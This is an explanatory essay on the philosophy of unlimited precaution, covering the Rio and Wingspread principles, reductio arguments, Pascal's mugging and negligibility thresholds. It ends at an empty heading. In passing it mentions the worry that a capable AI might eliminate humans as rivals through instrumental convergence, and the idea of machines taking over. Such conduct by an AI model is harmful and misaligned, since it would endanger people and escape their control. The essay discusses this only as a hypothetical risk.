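# Precaution against every conceivable future harm: whether the rule is absurd, and where justified caution ends

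## What would it mean to guard against every conceivable harm?

Precaution means acting against a harm that may never happen. People take precautions when they insure a house or fasten a seat belt, and governments do so when they require a manufacturer to test a drug before selling it. Since the 1970s lawmakers have also written precaution into environmental law as a principle, and philosophers, economists and lawyers have argued over how far it can be applied.

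Ordinary precaution has limits. A homeowner insures against fire but not against alien invasion, and would drop the fire policy if the premiums exceeded the value of the house. Unlimited precaution removes those limits and requires preventing every conceivable grave harm, no matter what that takes. The rule's breadth comes mostly from the word "conceivable", because a harm is conceivable if someone can describe it without contradiction, whether or not any evidence supports the description.

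The rule has two forms. The restraint form forbids any act that could conceivably cause grave harm. A man who lives by it will not lend his neighbour a ladder, because she could fall off. The elimination form requires him to remove anything that could conceivably cause him grave harm, so he poisons the neighbour's placid old spaniel because nobody can rule out that it will one day go for his throat. Both acts rest on the same reasoning, but the neighbour can borrow a ladder elsewhere, while killing the dog cannot be undone. The elimination form is at issue when people ask whether a capable AI would get rid of humans as possible rivals. That worry rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

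### What stands behind a threat

The mere possibility of harm is sometimes a good enough reason not to act, so the rule is not simply absurd. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this pattern a mere possibility argument: an act could lead to a bad outcome, so nobody should do it. In his example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to think the pistol is loaded, but the visitor should still listen to a bystander who warns that it might be. The possibility is presumably enough here because he gives up nothing by putting the gun down. Hansson finds the same argument much weaker against research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a target organ. They might prove toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than present treatments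 do. People can also produce such arguments endlessly, since almost any act could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

Threats can be sorted into four grades, from least to most supported: merely conceivable, compatible with known science, supported by some evidence, and probable. Tobacco can illustrate them all. It is merely conceivable that lighting a cigarette will wake a demon. It is compatible with known science that a new cigarette filter will pass every test and still cause some disease forty years later, since no established finding rules this out, though none points to it either. The danger of smoking itself was for years supported by some evidence but not proven. *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) recalls that researchers strongly suspected smoking caused lung cancer long before they could prove it, and that many smokers quit because of the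 suspicion. Today the harm is probable, and Hansson cites a figure of about half for the share of smokers who die early from the habit.

Unlimited precaution treats all four grades alike. Weaker rules draw a line somewhere among them, but deciding where is difficult because a threat can have scientific support and still be very unlikely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher David Resnik counts a threat as plausible when scientific arguments back the hypothesis, even if the people weighing it think the event almost impossible. A large asteroid striking next year would be such a case, because the mechanism is beyond dispute but the odds are tiny.

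Decision theorists also distinguish situations by how much the decision-maker knows. Under risk, she knows the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, she can still list the outcomes, but her probabilities are missing, partial or imprecise. Often she can only judge that one outcome is more likely than another, such as a flood than an earthquake, without putting a number on either. Under ignorance, she cannot list all the possible outcomes. When chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators around 1930, nobody had considered that they might damage the ozone layer. Hansson adds that with technologies nobody has built yet, people may also be unsure what their options are, which experts to trust and how to value the results.

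Unlimited precaution fits none of these situations well. Under risk, it ignores probabilities that the decision-maker has. Under ignorance, nobody can follow it except perhaps by doing nothing, because nobody can target a harm that no one has thought of. In practice, people who try to follow the rule guard only against the harms somebody happens to have mentioned, which Hansson lists as a fallacy.

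### Two texts and the words that separate them

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for or permit action against serious harm before the science is settled. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces it to German environmental legislation of the 1970s. Its first major appearance in a treaty was in 1987, when North Sea countries adopted a version for pollutants. The principle grew out of frustration with how regulators had behaved. With asbestos, for instance, they had waited for proof of the link to lung disease, which came too late for many people.

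Two later texts dominate the debate. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The second text came from a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Racine, Wisconsin. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the 32 participants included scientists, treaty negotiators and activists. They agreed that precautionary measures "should be taken" against any activity that "raises threats of harm" to human health or the environment, even if some of the causes and effects have not been fully established scientifically. They also put the burden of proof on the activity's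 proponent.

Sandin and colleagues break such principles down into the threat, the state of the evidence, the action and the force of the command. The comparison below of the two texts with unlimited precaution uses these four parts and adds the burden of proof.

| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread | Unlimited precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | any "threats of harm" to health or the environment | any grave harm |
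| Evidence | less than "full scientific certainty" | "some" causal links not "fully established" | none needed |
| Action | "cost-effective measures", according to a state's "capabilities" | "precautionary measures", with no mention of cost | whatever prevents the harm |
| Force | rules out one excuse for delay | "should be taken" | obligatory |
| Burden of proof | not mentioned | on the proponent | on the proponent, who must show that harm is impossible |

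The row on force matters most. Principle 15 limits the arguments a government may use but does not specify what it must do. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as he does not use scientific uncertainty as his justification. Sandin and colleagues therefore dislike the usual labels "weak" and "strong". They call the Rio version argumentative and the Wingspread version prescriptive, and they regard the difference as one of kind. Ruling out a single excuse is still useful where people rely on it, as the asbestos history suggests they did.

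Some of the Wingspread statement's language comes close to unlimited precaution. The statement calls for a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors", and the Science and Environmental Health Network announced that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", which nobody can do even for a ladder. On one point the statement goes further than unlimited precaution, since any harm triggers it, not only a grave one. But it calls for precaution when "some" causal links are not fully established, which implies that others are. The fact sheet that Raffensperger and colleagues published alongside it is milder still. It makes "substantial scientific evidence of any kind" the trigger for precaution and states that hazards are a part of life.

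The law they chose as a model is also mild. Joel Tickner, one of the participants, cited a Massachusetts act of 1989 that covers some 900 industrial chemicals. The act treats any amount of use as too much, but it requires firms only to look for alternatives, not to adopt them. Firms in the state cut their total use of toxic chemicals by 20 percent between 1990 and 1995. But these limits appear mostly in the commentary. As Turner and Hartzell observe, the statement never defines "threat", and a reader who counts the slightest indication of harm as a threat will find one in every risky activity.

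### How to argue from absurdity, and how to reply

Critics of precaution mostly argue by reductio. They assume the rule is right, derive a consequence from it and certain facts, and reject the rule because the consequence is absurd.

Sandin and colleagues illustrate the objection that such a rule is absurd in order to answer it. Their example is an imaginary food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that carries one chance in 10<sup>19</sup> of causing cancer over a 70-year life. If everyone now alive ate it for life, the chance of even a single case would be below one in a billion. Yet the rule would ban the dye, because cancer is a grave harm and food without the dye is almost as appetising. The National Association of Swedish Fishermen raised the same objection in earnest when Sweden was drafting a new environmental code, arguing that precaution would mean no fishing at all.

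A defender of the rule can answer by accepting the consequence, but how well that works depends on what the consequence is. Most people could live with a pointless ban on one dye, but far fewer could live with an end to fishing. If a rule both required and forbade the same act, its defender could not coherently accept that result.

Another answer is to reject a premise. A reductio always relies on facts as well as the rule, and the critic may have left some out. Perhaps the fishing ban does not follow, because people who depend on fish would go hungry, and hunger is also a grave harm. This reply defends fishing, but the rule still gives reasons both for and against the ban.

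The remaining answer to the critic is that nobody holds the rule. Sandin and colleagues give this answer, reporting that they could find no authoritative version of the precautionary principle that demands action without particular evidence of a hazard. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein met the same reply when he attacked a "strong" principle that requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his target a straw man because most formulations refer to severe dangers. That objection is fair for the Rio Declaration but less so for the Wingspread Statement, whose wording is not limited to severe dangers. In any case, anyone who gives this answer concedes that unlimited precaution is indefensible and defends better rules instead.

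### Who comes near the rule, and what milder rules inherit

Philosophers have stated something close to the rule, generally without endorsing it. Neil Manson's "catastrophe principle", as Turner and Hartzell report it, requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is epistemically possible, meaning possible for all anyone knows. That is slightly narrower than conceivable, though it excludes little. Manson formulated the principle in order to criticize it. In 2003 Martin Peterson proposed a rule that excludes any act with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed threshold, which is very nearly the restraint form in technical terms. Three years later he argued that precaution should be given up as a decision rule. Hans Jonas did believe in his own principle, that prophecies of doom should get more heed than prophecies of bliss, but he never settled how much more.

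Some legislation comes close to guarding against every conceivable harm. The Delaney Amendment in the United States bans every food additive that causes cancer, however slightly it raises the risk, though the ban still requires evidence that the additive is carcinogenic. The Food and Drug Administration found even this too strict, and justified not obeying it by appealing to a negligibility threshold, a probability below which a risk is left out of the decision. The closest equivalent in security policy is the "one percent doctrine" associated with US Vice President Dick Cheney, which treats a one percent chance of some kinds of attack as a certainty.

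Almost nobody holds the rule outright, so the practical question is how many of its faults remain in the rules that people do hold. One possible fault is in how much evidence a rule requires before it applies. Turner and Hartzell point out that if a rule needs almost no evidence, it comes close to Manson's catastrophe principle, and if it needs a lot, it doesn't apply in the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. Another is in how much weight the rule then gives to catastrophe. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that unless a principle has a proviso allowing some catastrophic risk, any increase in that risk, however small, can outweigh any benefit. A rule without such a proviso may seem moderate but still work like the unlimited one whenever a catastrophe is possible.

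Of the strict rule's problems, contradiction is the hardest to fix by weakening the rule. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel contrasts a version that bans any activity that might lead to irreversible harm with one that requires a substitute, where feasible, once there is some scientific evidence of harm. Steel argues that an evidence threshold cannot by itself keep a rule consistent, because the precaution's own harms may also meet the threshold. For example, surgeons give patients antibiotics to prevent infection, but heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Good evidence supports both dangers, so a rule that forbids every well-supported danger recommends both giving the drug and withholding it.

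## Does such a rule forbid everything, including itself?

Surgeons deciding whether to use antibiotics have good evidence for the dangers of both infection and resistant bacteria. Unlimited precaution requires no evidence of danger, so the same conflict arises over every act, however trivial. Sandin and colleagues, who defend milder rules, give the example of taking a day off tomorrow. Through some long chain of events, the day off could start a world war, and so could going to work. They credit the objection to McKinney (1996) and Neil Manson (1999).

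The argument goes as follows:

1. The restraint form forbids any choice that could conceivably cause grave harm.
2. For any act, someone can describe, without contradiction, a chain of events that leads from doing it to a catastrophe.
3. For the same act, someone can just as consistently describe a chain that leads from not doing it to a catastrophe.
4. So the rule forbids doing the act and also forbids not doing it.

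Step 4 is not yet a contradiction, since a badly drafted law can also forbid every option. It becomes one if we assume that forbidding people not to do something amounts to requiring them to do it, because the rule then both requires and forbids the same action. Without that assumption, the rule is still impossible to obey.

A health ministry that consulted the rule about a new vaccine would get these instructions:

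| Choice | A catastrophe that someone can describe | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the vaccine | Thirty years later, everyone who had it dies of a brain disease | Do not approve |
| Refuse the vaccine | The virus mutates in people without protection and kills most of humanity | Do not refuse |
| Wait for another trial | The same mutation happens during the trial | Do not wait |

A trial would normally help the ministry choose, but it makes no difference here because the brain disease is just as easy to describe even if 40,000 volunteers stay healthy.

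Adopting the rule is itself a choice, and the rule forbids it, because a ministry that adopts the rule might conceivably turn down the one vaccine that would have stopped a plague. The rule also forbids rejecting itself, because a ministry without the rule might conceivably approve a vaccine that kills everyone.

### Risks on all sides

Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, reaches a similar conclusion from real risks instead of merely conceivable ones. He argues that the precautionary principle in its strongest forms "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between", because every option carries risks. Aggressive steps against terrorism or nuclear power create new dangers, so the principle forbids those steps too. He had already complained in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all".

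In that earlier article, Sunstein counts a risk only if it has some minimal scientific plausibility, to avoid what he calls palpable absurdity. His argument therefore depends on the facts of each case. Suppose a toymaker can replace a lead paint with an equally priced one that good evidence shows is harmless. Only the lead paint poses a plausible grave danger, so the principle clearly favors the switch. The argument from conceivability would still apply, since someone can always describe a disaster that begins with the new paint.

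Many people think the principle guides them, which is odd if it gives no direction. In *Behind the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of the same book, Sunstein answers that it works only when those who apply it "wear blinders" and overlook some of the risks. A person who is afraid of flying may never think about the danger of driving instead. Someone who refuses a medicine may not consider what the disease will do untreated.

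Sunstein attributes this selective view of risk to five habits of mind. People judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, so air travel worries them more than heat waves do. They focus on the worst outcome and neglect how unlikely it is. Losses bother them more than missed gains, so they give more weight to a new drug's side effects than to the cures a ban would prevent. Many also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. Finally, they tend to look at one problem at a time and overlook the remedy's effects elsewhere.

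Governments' behavior fits this account. When Sunstein wrote, Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. He doubts that anyone can rank countries by how cautious they are, since each is cautious about some risks and relaxed about others. Self-interest also influences these choices. He writes that European farmers invoked precaution to hold back American competitors, who were far more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

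This explains how people can overlook the conflict, but it doesn't prove that every one-sided worry is a mistake, since sometimes people focus on one risk because it really is larger. People who dislike regulation can overlook risks too. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project on the psychology of moral decisions, observes that they often give more weight to immediate profits than to distant harms, as when a company has an AI product to sell now and AI might cause a disaster later.

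### Opposite catastrophes

In a 2002 paper described by Turner and Hartzell, Manson compares this kind of precaution with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that it is prudent to believe in God because so much is at stake if God exists. Belief is a precaution against eternal suffering, and the mere possibility of that suffering is supposed to be reason enough to believe. The standard objection is that there might be a different god, who rewards people who follow the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to be safe. Manson makes the same objection to his catastrophe principle, because for all anyone knows, the remedy could itself cause a catastrophe.

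The opposite catastrophe cancels the first if a decision-maker weighs the two and has no reason to think either one likelier or worse. She can then decide on other grounds, such as the good that the vaccine did in trials. Unlimited precaution prohibits whatever might lead to a catastrophe, without weighing one possibility against another, so under that rule she faces two prohibitions.

Infinite stakes cause trouble even for someone who weighs harms by their probability. If damnation is infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero gives an infinite expected loss. A one-in-two chance of damnation is then no worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance, so if a person risks damnation whichever option they choose, neither option is a better bet.

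The objection is still in use. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) model a "many muggers" reply on it. They are responding to a puzzle in which a mugger offers someone a tiny probability of an enormous reward.

### When a mere possibility counts

Manson's objection works against any precaution supported only by the mere possibility of harm. It would be too broad if it also worked against a bystander's warning to a visitor not to fire a new pistol at his own head. Hansson offers two tests for telling the two kinds of case apart.

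Hansson's test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result of the same act that is at least as plausible and important. Critics of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small devices, warned that it could produce insect-sized flying robots that armies would use for attacks. But if such robots are possible, states could also use them to spy on one another, and good intelligence may make war less likely. The critics can answer that terrorists would use the robots too, and defenders of nanotechnology can reply that the robots would help to find terrorists. Hansson does not settle the dispute, but he values the test because it makes people examine their assumptions.

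The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the act. Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between people who have it and people who don't. Any useful technology would do the same, including whatever was funded instead, so the gap is no reason to stop nanotechnology in particular. Hansson applies the same reasoning to the possibility that an act will start a war. Almost any act could, so he would leave that possibility out of most decisions unless there is reason to think it more credible for one option than for another.

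Neither test needs probabilities. Hansson also counts one outcome as "not less plausible" than another when nobody can tell which is more plausible. But once someone has evidence that the feared outcome is more likely than its opposite, a critic can no longer rebut the warning just by naming that opposite.

The pistol case passes both tests. One can describe a disaster that follows from putting the pistol down, for instance because the shot would have woken a night watchman in a burning building. That story is as conceivable as the bystander's, but nothing the visitor knows makes it as credible. He knows that pistols are made to fire bullets and what a bullet does to a head, and that general knowledge gives the bystander's warning its force.

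### Removing every possible enemy

The elimination form has a different problem. A man who must remove whatever could conceivably harm him has to remove more than his neighbour's spaniel. The stranger beside him on the bus could be planning to kill him. His small daughter could grow up to poison him for the inheritance. A friendly state could elect a tyrant and invade, and a herd of cows could pass on a fatal virus. None of these possibilities involves a contradiction, so the rule requires him to get rid of the stranger, the daughter, the state and the cows.

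Most people would reject the rule because it requires murdering innocent people. Someone who cared only about his own survival could accept that, but the rule would not keep him safe. If he kills the stranger, he gives the stranger's brother a motive for revenge. If he attacks the friendly state, its allies arm themselves, and the soldiers he needs for the attack could turn on him. To follow the rule, he must then remove the brother, the allies and the soldiers, which takes new helpers and makes new enemies.

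Taken alone, the elimination form sets him a task he can never finish, because even if he were alone on the planet, a falling rock could kill him. It also requires him to remove himself, since he could conceivably do himself grave harm. The elimination form becomes contradictory when he also accepts the restraint form, which forbids the attacks that elimination requires.

In making the case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush argued that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long". Sunstein considers this essentially the same reasoning as that of environmentalists who want to regulate pesticides before the science is settled. Bush claimed to see an actual threat, so he was not applying unlimited precaution. But war has risks too, and in that sentence he mentioned only the risk of waiting.

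### Three attempts to save the rule

A defender could apply the rule only to new or man-made dangers. The ministry would then ignore the virus, which is natural, and refuse the vaccine. This gives a clear answer but leaves people unprotected from the disease. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists a "fallacy of naturalness" among ten common errors in public debates about risk, and Sunstein points out that tobacco is natural. The limit also fails to make the rule consistent, because someone can still describe a man-made catastrophe that follows from refusal, such as riots over the missing vaccine that lead to a coup and a nuclear war.

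Newness can still matter, because people have less experience of new things. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the University of East Anglia philosopher Rupert Read argues that if manufacturers had cooled refrigerators with bromine instead of chlorofluorocarbons, the damage to the ozone layer would have come too fast for anyone to stop it. He therefore wants some technologies tested for a long time in closed conditions and others introduced slowly and on a small scale. This supports caution with untried substances, but it depends on what chemists know about bromine and on how little anyone knows about a new product at first.

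Another way to avoid the contradiction is to count only the harms that people do, not the harms they let happen. The rule would then always permit doing nothing. Many people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to leave him in it, but few of them think that leaving him is always acceptable. The revised rule would always permit leaving him, and it would forbid throwing him a rope because the rope could conceivably strangle him.

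The distinction between acts and omissions is also hard to apply to governments. Banning a product is an act, so the rule would forbid bans along with vaccines. Turner and Hartzell note that failing to regulate an activity might count as contributing to it, in which case regulators could not comply by doing nothing. A defender who makes this reply must also give up the elimination form, because leaving a possible enemy alone is an omission, which the rule now always permits, while attacking him is an act that could conceivably end in catastrophe.

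Read rejects this solution, since he applies precaution to harm from inaction too. He argues instead that a proper precautionary principle never has to consider mad threats, such as a Giant Pumpkin that takes revenge on the Earth for some unknown slight. He admits that no algorithm separates mad threats from credible ones, but he thinks the distinction is too basic to need one and that people draw it by judgement.

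Read draws support from *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes on what people must take for granted before they can investigate anything. Someone who doubts that she has two hands has nothing more certain to check the doubt against. Doubts need grounds, and Wittgenstein wrote that "the game of doubting itself presupposes certainty". Read holds that a person who tried to guard against every contingency would be doubting everything at once, and that such a project has no definite sense.

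The parallel between doubts and threats is loose. A woman can imagine her day off leading to a war without doubting anything she believes, so unlimited precaution makes sense as an instruction, even if nobody can follow it. Wittgenstein's point has more force against the precautions themselves. Anyone who takes a precaution relies on it to work, and she could not rely on any precaution if every conceivable failure counted against it.

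Read defends a different rule, which requires a real possibility of serious harm and not a merely logical one. Unlimited precaution has no such requirement. This protects his principle from the pumpkin example, but judgement helps less when sensible people disagree. For instance, he doesn't call the idea of machines taking over and eliminating humanity mad, but he says he worries about it less than some others do, because either climate collapse or a deliberate move to a simpler way of life would probably come first and stop it. A reader who doubts that forecast will take the threat more seriously, and *On Certainty* offers no way to settle which of them is right.

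Read also denies that his principle paralyses anyone. He argues that staying at home for ever to avoid traffic is not cautious, because lack of exercise is dangerous too. In his view, a cautious person has to consider what is safer on balance, and should look for other options when both choices are dangerous. Faced with a choice between genetically modified crops and heavy use of pesticides, he would turn to organic farming and similar methods. This advice is sensible only for someone who has already dismissed merely conceivable harms. Anyone else would have to reject organic farming too, since it could conceivably end in a famine.

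### Rules that ask for evidence

The reductio proves that a harm's being conceivable is not enough reason to act. Every option could conceivably lead to catastrophe, so conceivability never favours one option over another. A precaution therefore needs a reason to think the harm more credible under one option than another. The pistol example suggests that this reason need not be evidence about the particular case. Read relies on the same point when he says that people can avoid new forms of pollution without evidence that these are harmful. General experience of guns or pollution can be enough when caution requires little sacrifice.

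The argument does not refute rules that require evidence. Sandin and colleagues report that Sweden's 1985 chemicals legislation required a "reasonable scientific foundation" before precautionary measures. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, officials should identify potentially harmful effects and evaluate the science before they invoke the principle. Under either rule, an opponent cannot block a measure just by imagining that it will end in nuclear war, because he has to support that claim with evidence too.

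Such rules can still lead to a conflict like the surgeons', but Sunstein does not object to the milder ones. He calls the Commission's approach generally sensible, partly because officials following it examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. A ministry with evidence that a vaccine causes rare heart inflammation, and that the disease kills far more people, can choose between the two harms by comparing how likely and how bad each one is.

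## How small must a probability be before it may be ignored?

A ministry that weighs a vaccine's dangers by their likelihood and severity is using expected value, the sum of all outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. This usually prevents remote risks from getting too much weight. A project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive causes 0.008 expected deaths, so a government that would pay $10 million to save a life should pay at most $80,000 to remove the risk.

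The answer changes if the government also counts people who are not yet born. Suppose 10<sup>30</sup> people could live in the future if humanity survives. The same one-in-a-trillion risk then means an expected loss of 10<sup>18</sup> lives, and the government should spend everything it has to remove it. This is almost unlimited precaution, except that the harm must have a probability above zero. The government also cannot rely on the risks of approving and refusing the project to cancel out. If both could end humanity, and approving is more likely to do so by one chance in a quadrillion, the expected difference is 10<sup>15</sup> lives, which outweighs any ordinary benefit.

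### The mugger's offer

The stakes in Pascal's wager are infinite, but very large finite stakes cause much the same trouble. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows this in a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres, which is 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the man has that much.

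The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has these powers and will use them to keep his promise. He values his wallet at one happy day, so he would break even on a promise of 10 quadrillion days. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which makes the expected gain nearly 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. He would hand it over by the same arithmetic if the mugger threatened him with that many days of torture. Bostrom credits the puzzle's name to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

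Pascal's first reply was a good one, because no promise could tempt him if his confidence always fell at least as fast as the promise grew. But there seems little reason for it to keep falling that fast once magic is involved, since a man who can grant 10 quadrillion days might grant 1,000 quadrillion just as easily. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) removes the magic and builds a mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday act will affect it.

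Warnings about AI can look like Pascal's muggings too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, claiming a big enough disaster would rule out almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works only if those probabilities deserve some trust, and the paper acknowledges that such figures are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements.

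### Fifty thousand good trades

Pascal could protect himself by refusing all long shots, but this creates problems of its own. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and its owner dies that night.

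Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, every trade in the series is an improvement, and any sure thing is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. On a timid theory, there is a point in the series after which no increase in the prize, however great, can make up for a slight drop in its probability. The only other option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

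The same choice arises for the harms that precaution is meant to prevent. A person who is reckless about harms would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid any chance, however small, of a sufficiently longer period of it. Unlimited precaution requires this, and so does maximizing expected value if there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be. A person who is timid about harms would sometimes choose the risk of a vastly greater harm over the risk of a modest one because the greater harm was slightly less likely.

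Beckstead and Thomas find both attitudes implausible, and they think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about harms. Such timidity would make sense if there were a limit to how bad harms could be, but another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less because many years came before it. Risk aversion doesn't support it either. In standard utility theory, extreme risk aversion can make someone timid about gains, but timidity about harms requires extreme risk seeking.

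A limit on value also makes decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If the universe already contained almost as much good as could count, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value. The value of helping them would therefore depend on how well things had gone long ago in remote galaxies.

### Adding up the ignored risks

People who want to avoid recklessness often turn to a negligibility threshold, a probability below which a possible outcome may be ignored. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that very small probabilities should count as zero. Such a threshold justifies refusing the mugger, and it lets the shopper, the driver and the regulator act without guarding against very improbable harms.

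The main weakness of a probability threshold is that small risks add up. Suppose a government ignores any risk of catastrophe below one in 10,000 and receives 10,000 applications, each with an independent risk of one in 100,000. It approves them all. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 9.5 percent. A company could also divide a single dangerous project into stages until each stage fell below the threshold.

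A rule that ignores every unlikely outcome also depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Beckstead and Thomas consider a one-in-two chance of ten happy years. Those years could unfold in many slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely, so a person who followed the rule would give the chance no value. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and discounting only those at either end, where the combined probability of an outcome at least that bad, or at least that good, is below the threshold. The discounted outcomes are used only to break ties. This makes the level of detail irrelevant, but it doesn't help the government in the example, which still considers ten thousand applications separately and finds a negligible risk in each.

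Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that a threshold below which risks may be ignored has no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. They argue that following one will either mean ignoring risks that matter, even the sure death of a person, or be impossible for people with ordinary abilities and limited information. For example, if a factory's fumes are certain to kill one of ten million residents, each resident's own risk is only one in ten million, which could fall below the threshold even though someone is sure to die.

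The risk researchers Aven and Seif defended the threshold as useful in practice. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), Stefánsson and Lundgren answer them and describe the original dilemma as a choice between applying the threshold locally, to one risk at a time, and applying it globally, to all risks together. Applying it locally misses the 9.5 percent, and applying it globally requires knowing what all the risks are.

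### Two moderate rules that fail

Peterson's 2006 argument against precaution as a decision rule starts from a moderate version of the rule. If two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither probability is negligible, a regulator following this version prefers the act less likely to lead to one, as long as the difference in probability is large enough. The regulator can weigh smaller differences against ordinary benefits.

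Suppose she treats a difference of more than one percentage point as decisive, and has to choose between three policies on pesticides:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Lives saved by better harvests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | none |
| B | 1.6% | 10 million |
| C | 2.2% | 20 million |

She prefers B to A because B is only 0.6 points riskier and she thinks the harvests are worth it. She prefers C to B for the same reason. But C is 1.2 points riskier than A, so she prefers A to C. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. She would refuse a manufacturer who asked her to move straight from A to C, but the manufacturer could get her to accept C by asking for B first and C a year later.

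Peterson proved that the conflict is general. His proof assumed transitivity, a dominance principle, and the condition that better ordinary outcomes can exactly balance some increase in the risk of catastrophe. Steel objected to the requirement of an exact balance. A regulator who can only sort outcomes into excellent, good, poor and catastrophic, and evidence into strong, some, minimal and merely possible, cannot say which improvement would exactly balance an increase in risk.

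In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) also objects that Peterson's condition assumes people can measure catastrophes and ordinary goods on a common scale, which many supporters of precaution deny. He adds that Peterson's version of the rule accounts for only the most likely catastrophe for each act, and can give different answers for different descriptions of the same problem.

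The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson answers most of this in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. His first theorem drops the dominance principle and needs only that ordinary benefits can sometimes at least make up for a greater risk of catastrophe. The benefits need not exactly balance the risk, so the theorem can hold even where two goods have no precise exchange rate. He thinks most people already accept such trade-offs. For instance, they support AI research despite warnings that it could end in catastrophe, because it promises fewer road deaths and more accurate diagnoses. Once someone accepts one small increase in risk, she can accept another, and enough of them add up to a difference that the rule forbids. Stefánsson's reply to Boyer-Kassem's point about descriptions is that some standard decision theories have the same feature.

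His second theorem concerns a rule that allows a risk of catastrophe up to a fixed threshold and rules out any option above it if a safer one is available. This rule can satisfy transitivity, but it violates a principle he calls sub-alternative dominance. Under that principle, an option that is at least as good as another in every part is also at least as good overall, provided the parts do not affect each other.

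Two farm chemicals might each have an independent 0.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and benefits that justify that risk. A rule that ignores risks below 1 percent would approve each one separately. Together they carry a risk of about 1.2 percent, so the rule prefers banning both to approving both. The principle that choices acceptable separately should also be acceptable together makes an exception when the choices interact, as when someone would enjoy a few drinks on any given evening but does not want to drink every evening. That exception does not apply here, because the chemicals do not interact.

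Supporters of precaution might accept that reversal, since the combined risk is higher. A worse problem is the practical one that a planner who follows the rule can't assess chemicals as farmers apply for them. She has to consider at once every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval, and Stefánsson points out that nobody can do this. She could set a limit on total catastrophic risk and count each approval against it, but then the first applicants might use it up on chemicals of little value.

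Stefánsson says the theorems apply to precaution as a rule for choosing between policies when the planner can judge at least some outcomes likelier than others. They do not cover complete ignorance, or readings of the precautionary principle as advice on what to believe or how to frame a decision. They also do not apply to the view that refuses all trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary goods, which he finds too implausible to discuss. Stefánsson reports that Steel takes the results as a list of the principles that a defender of precaution must give up.

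### Black holes at CERN

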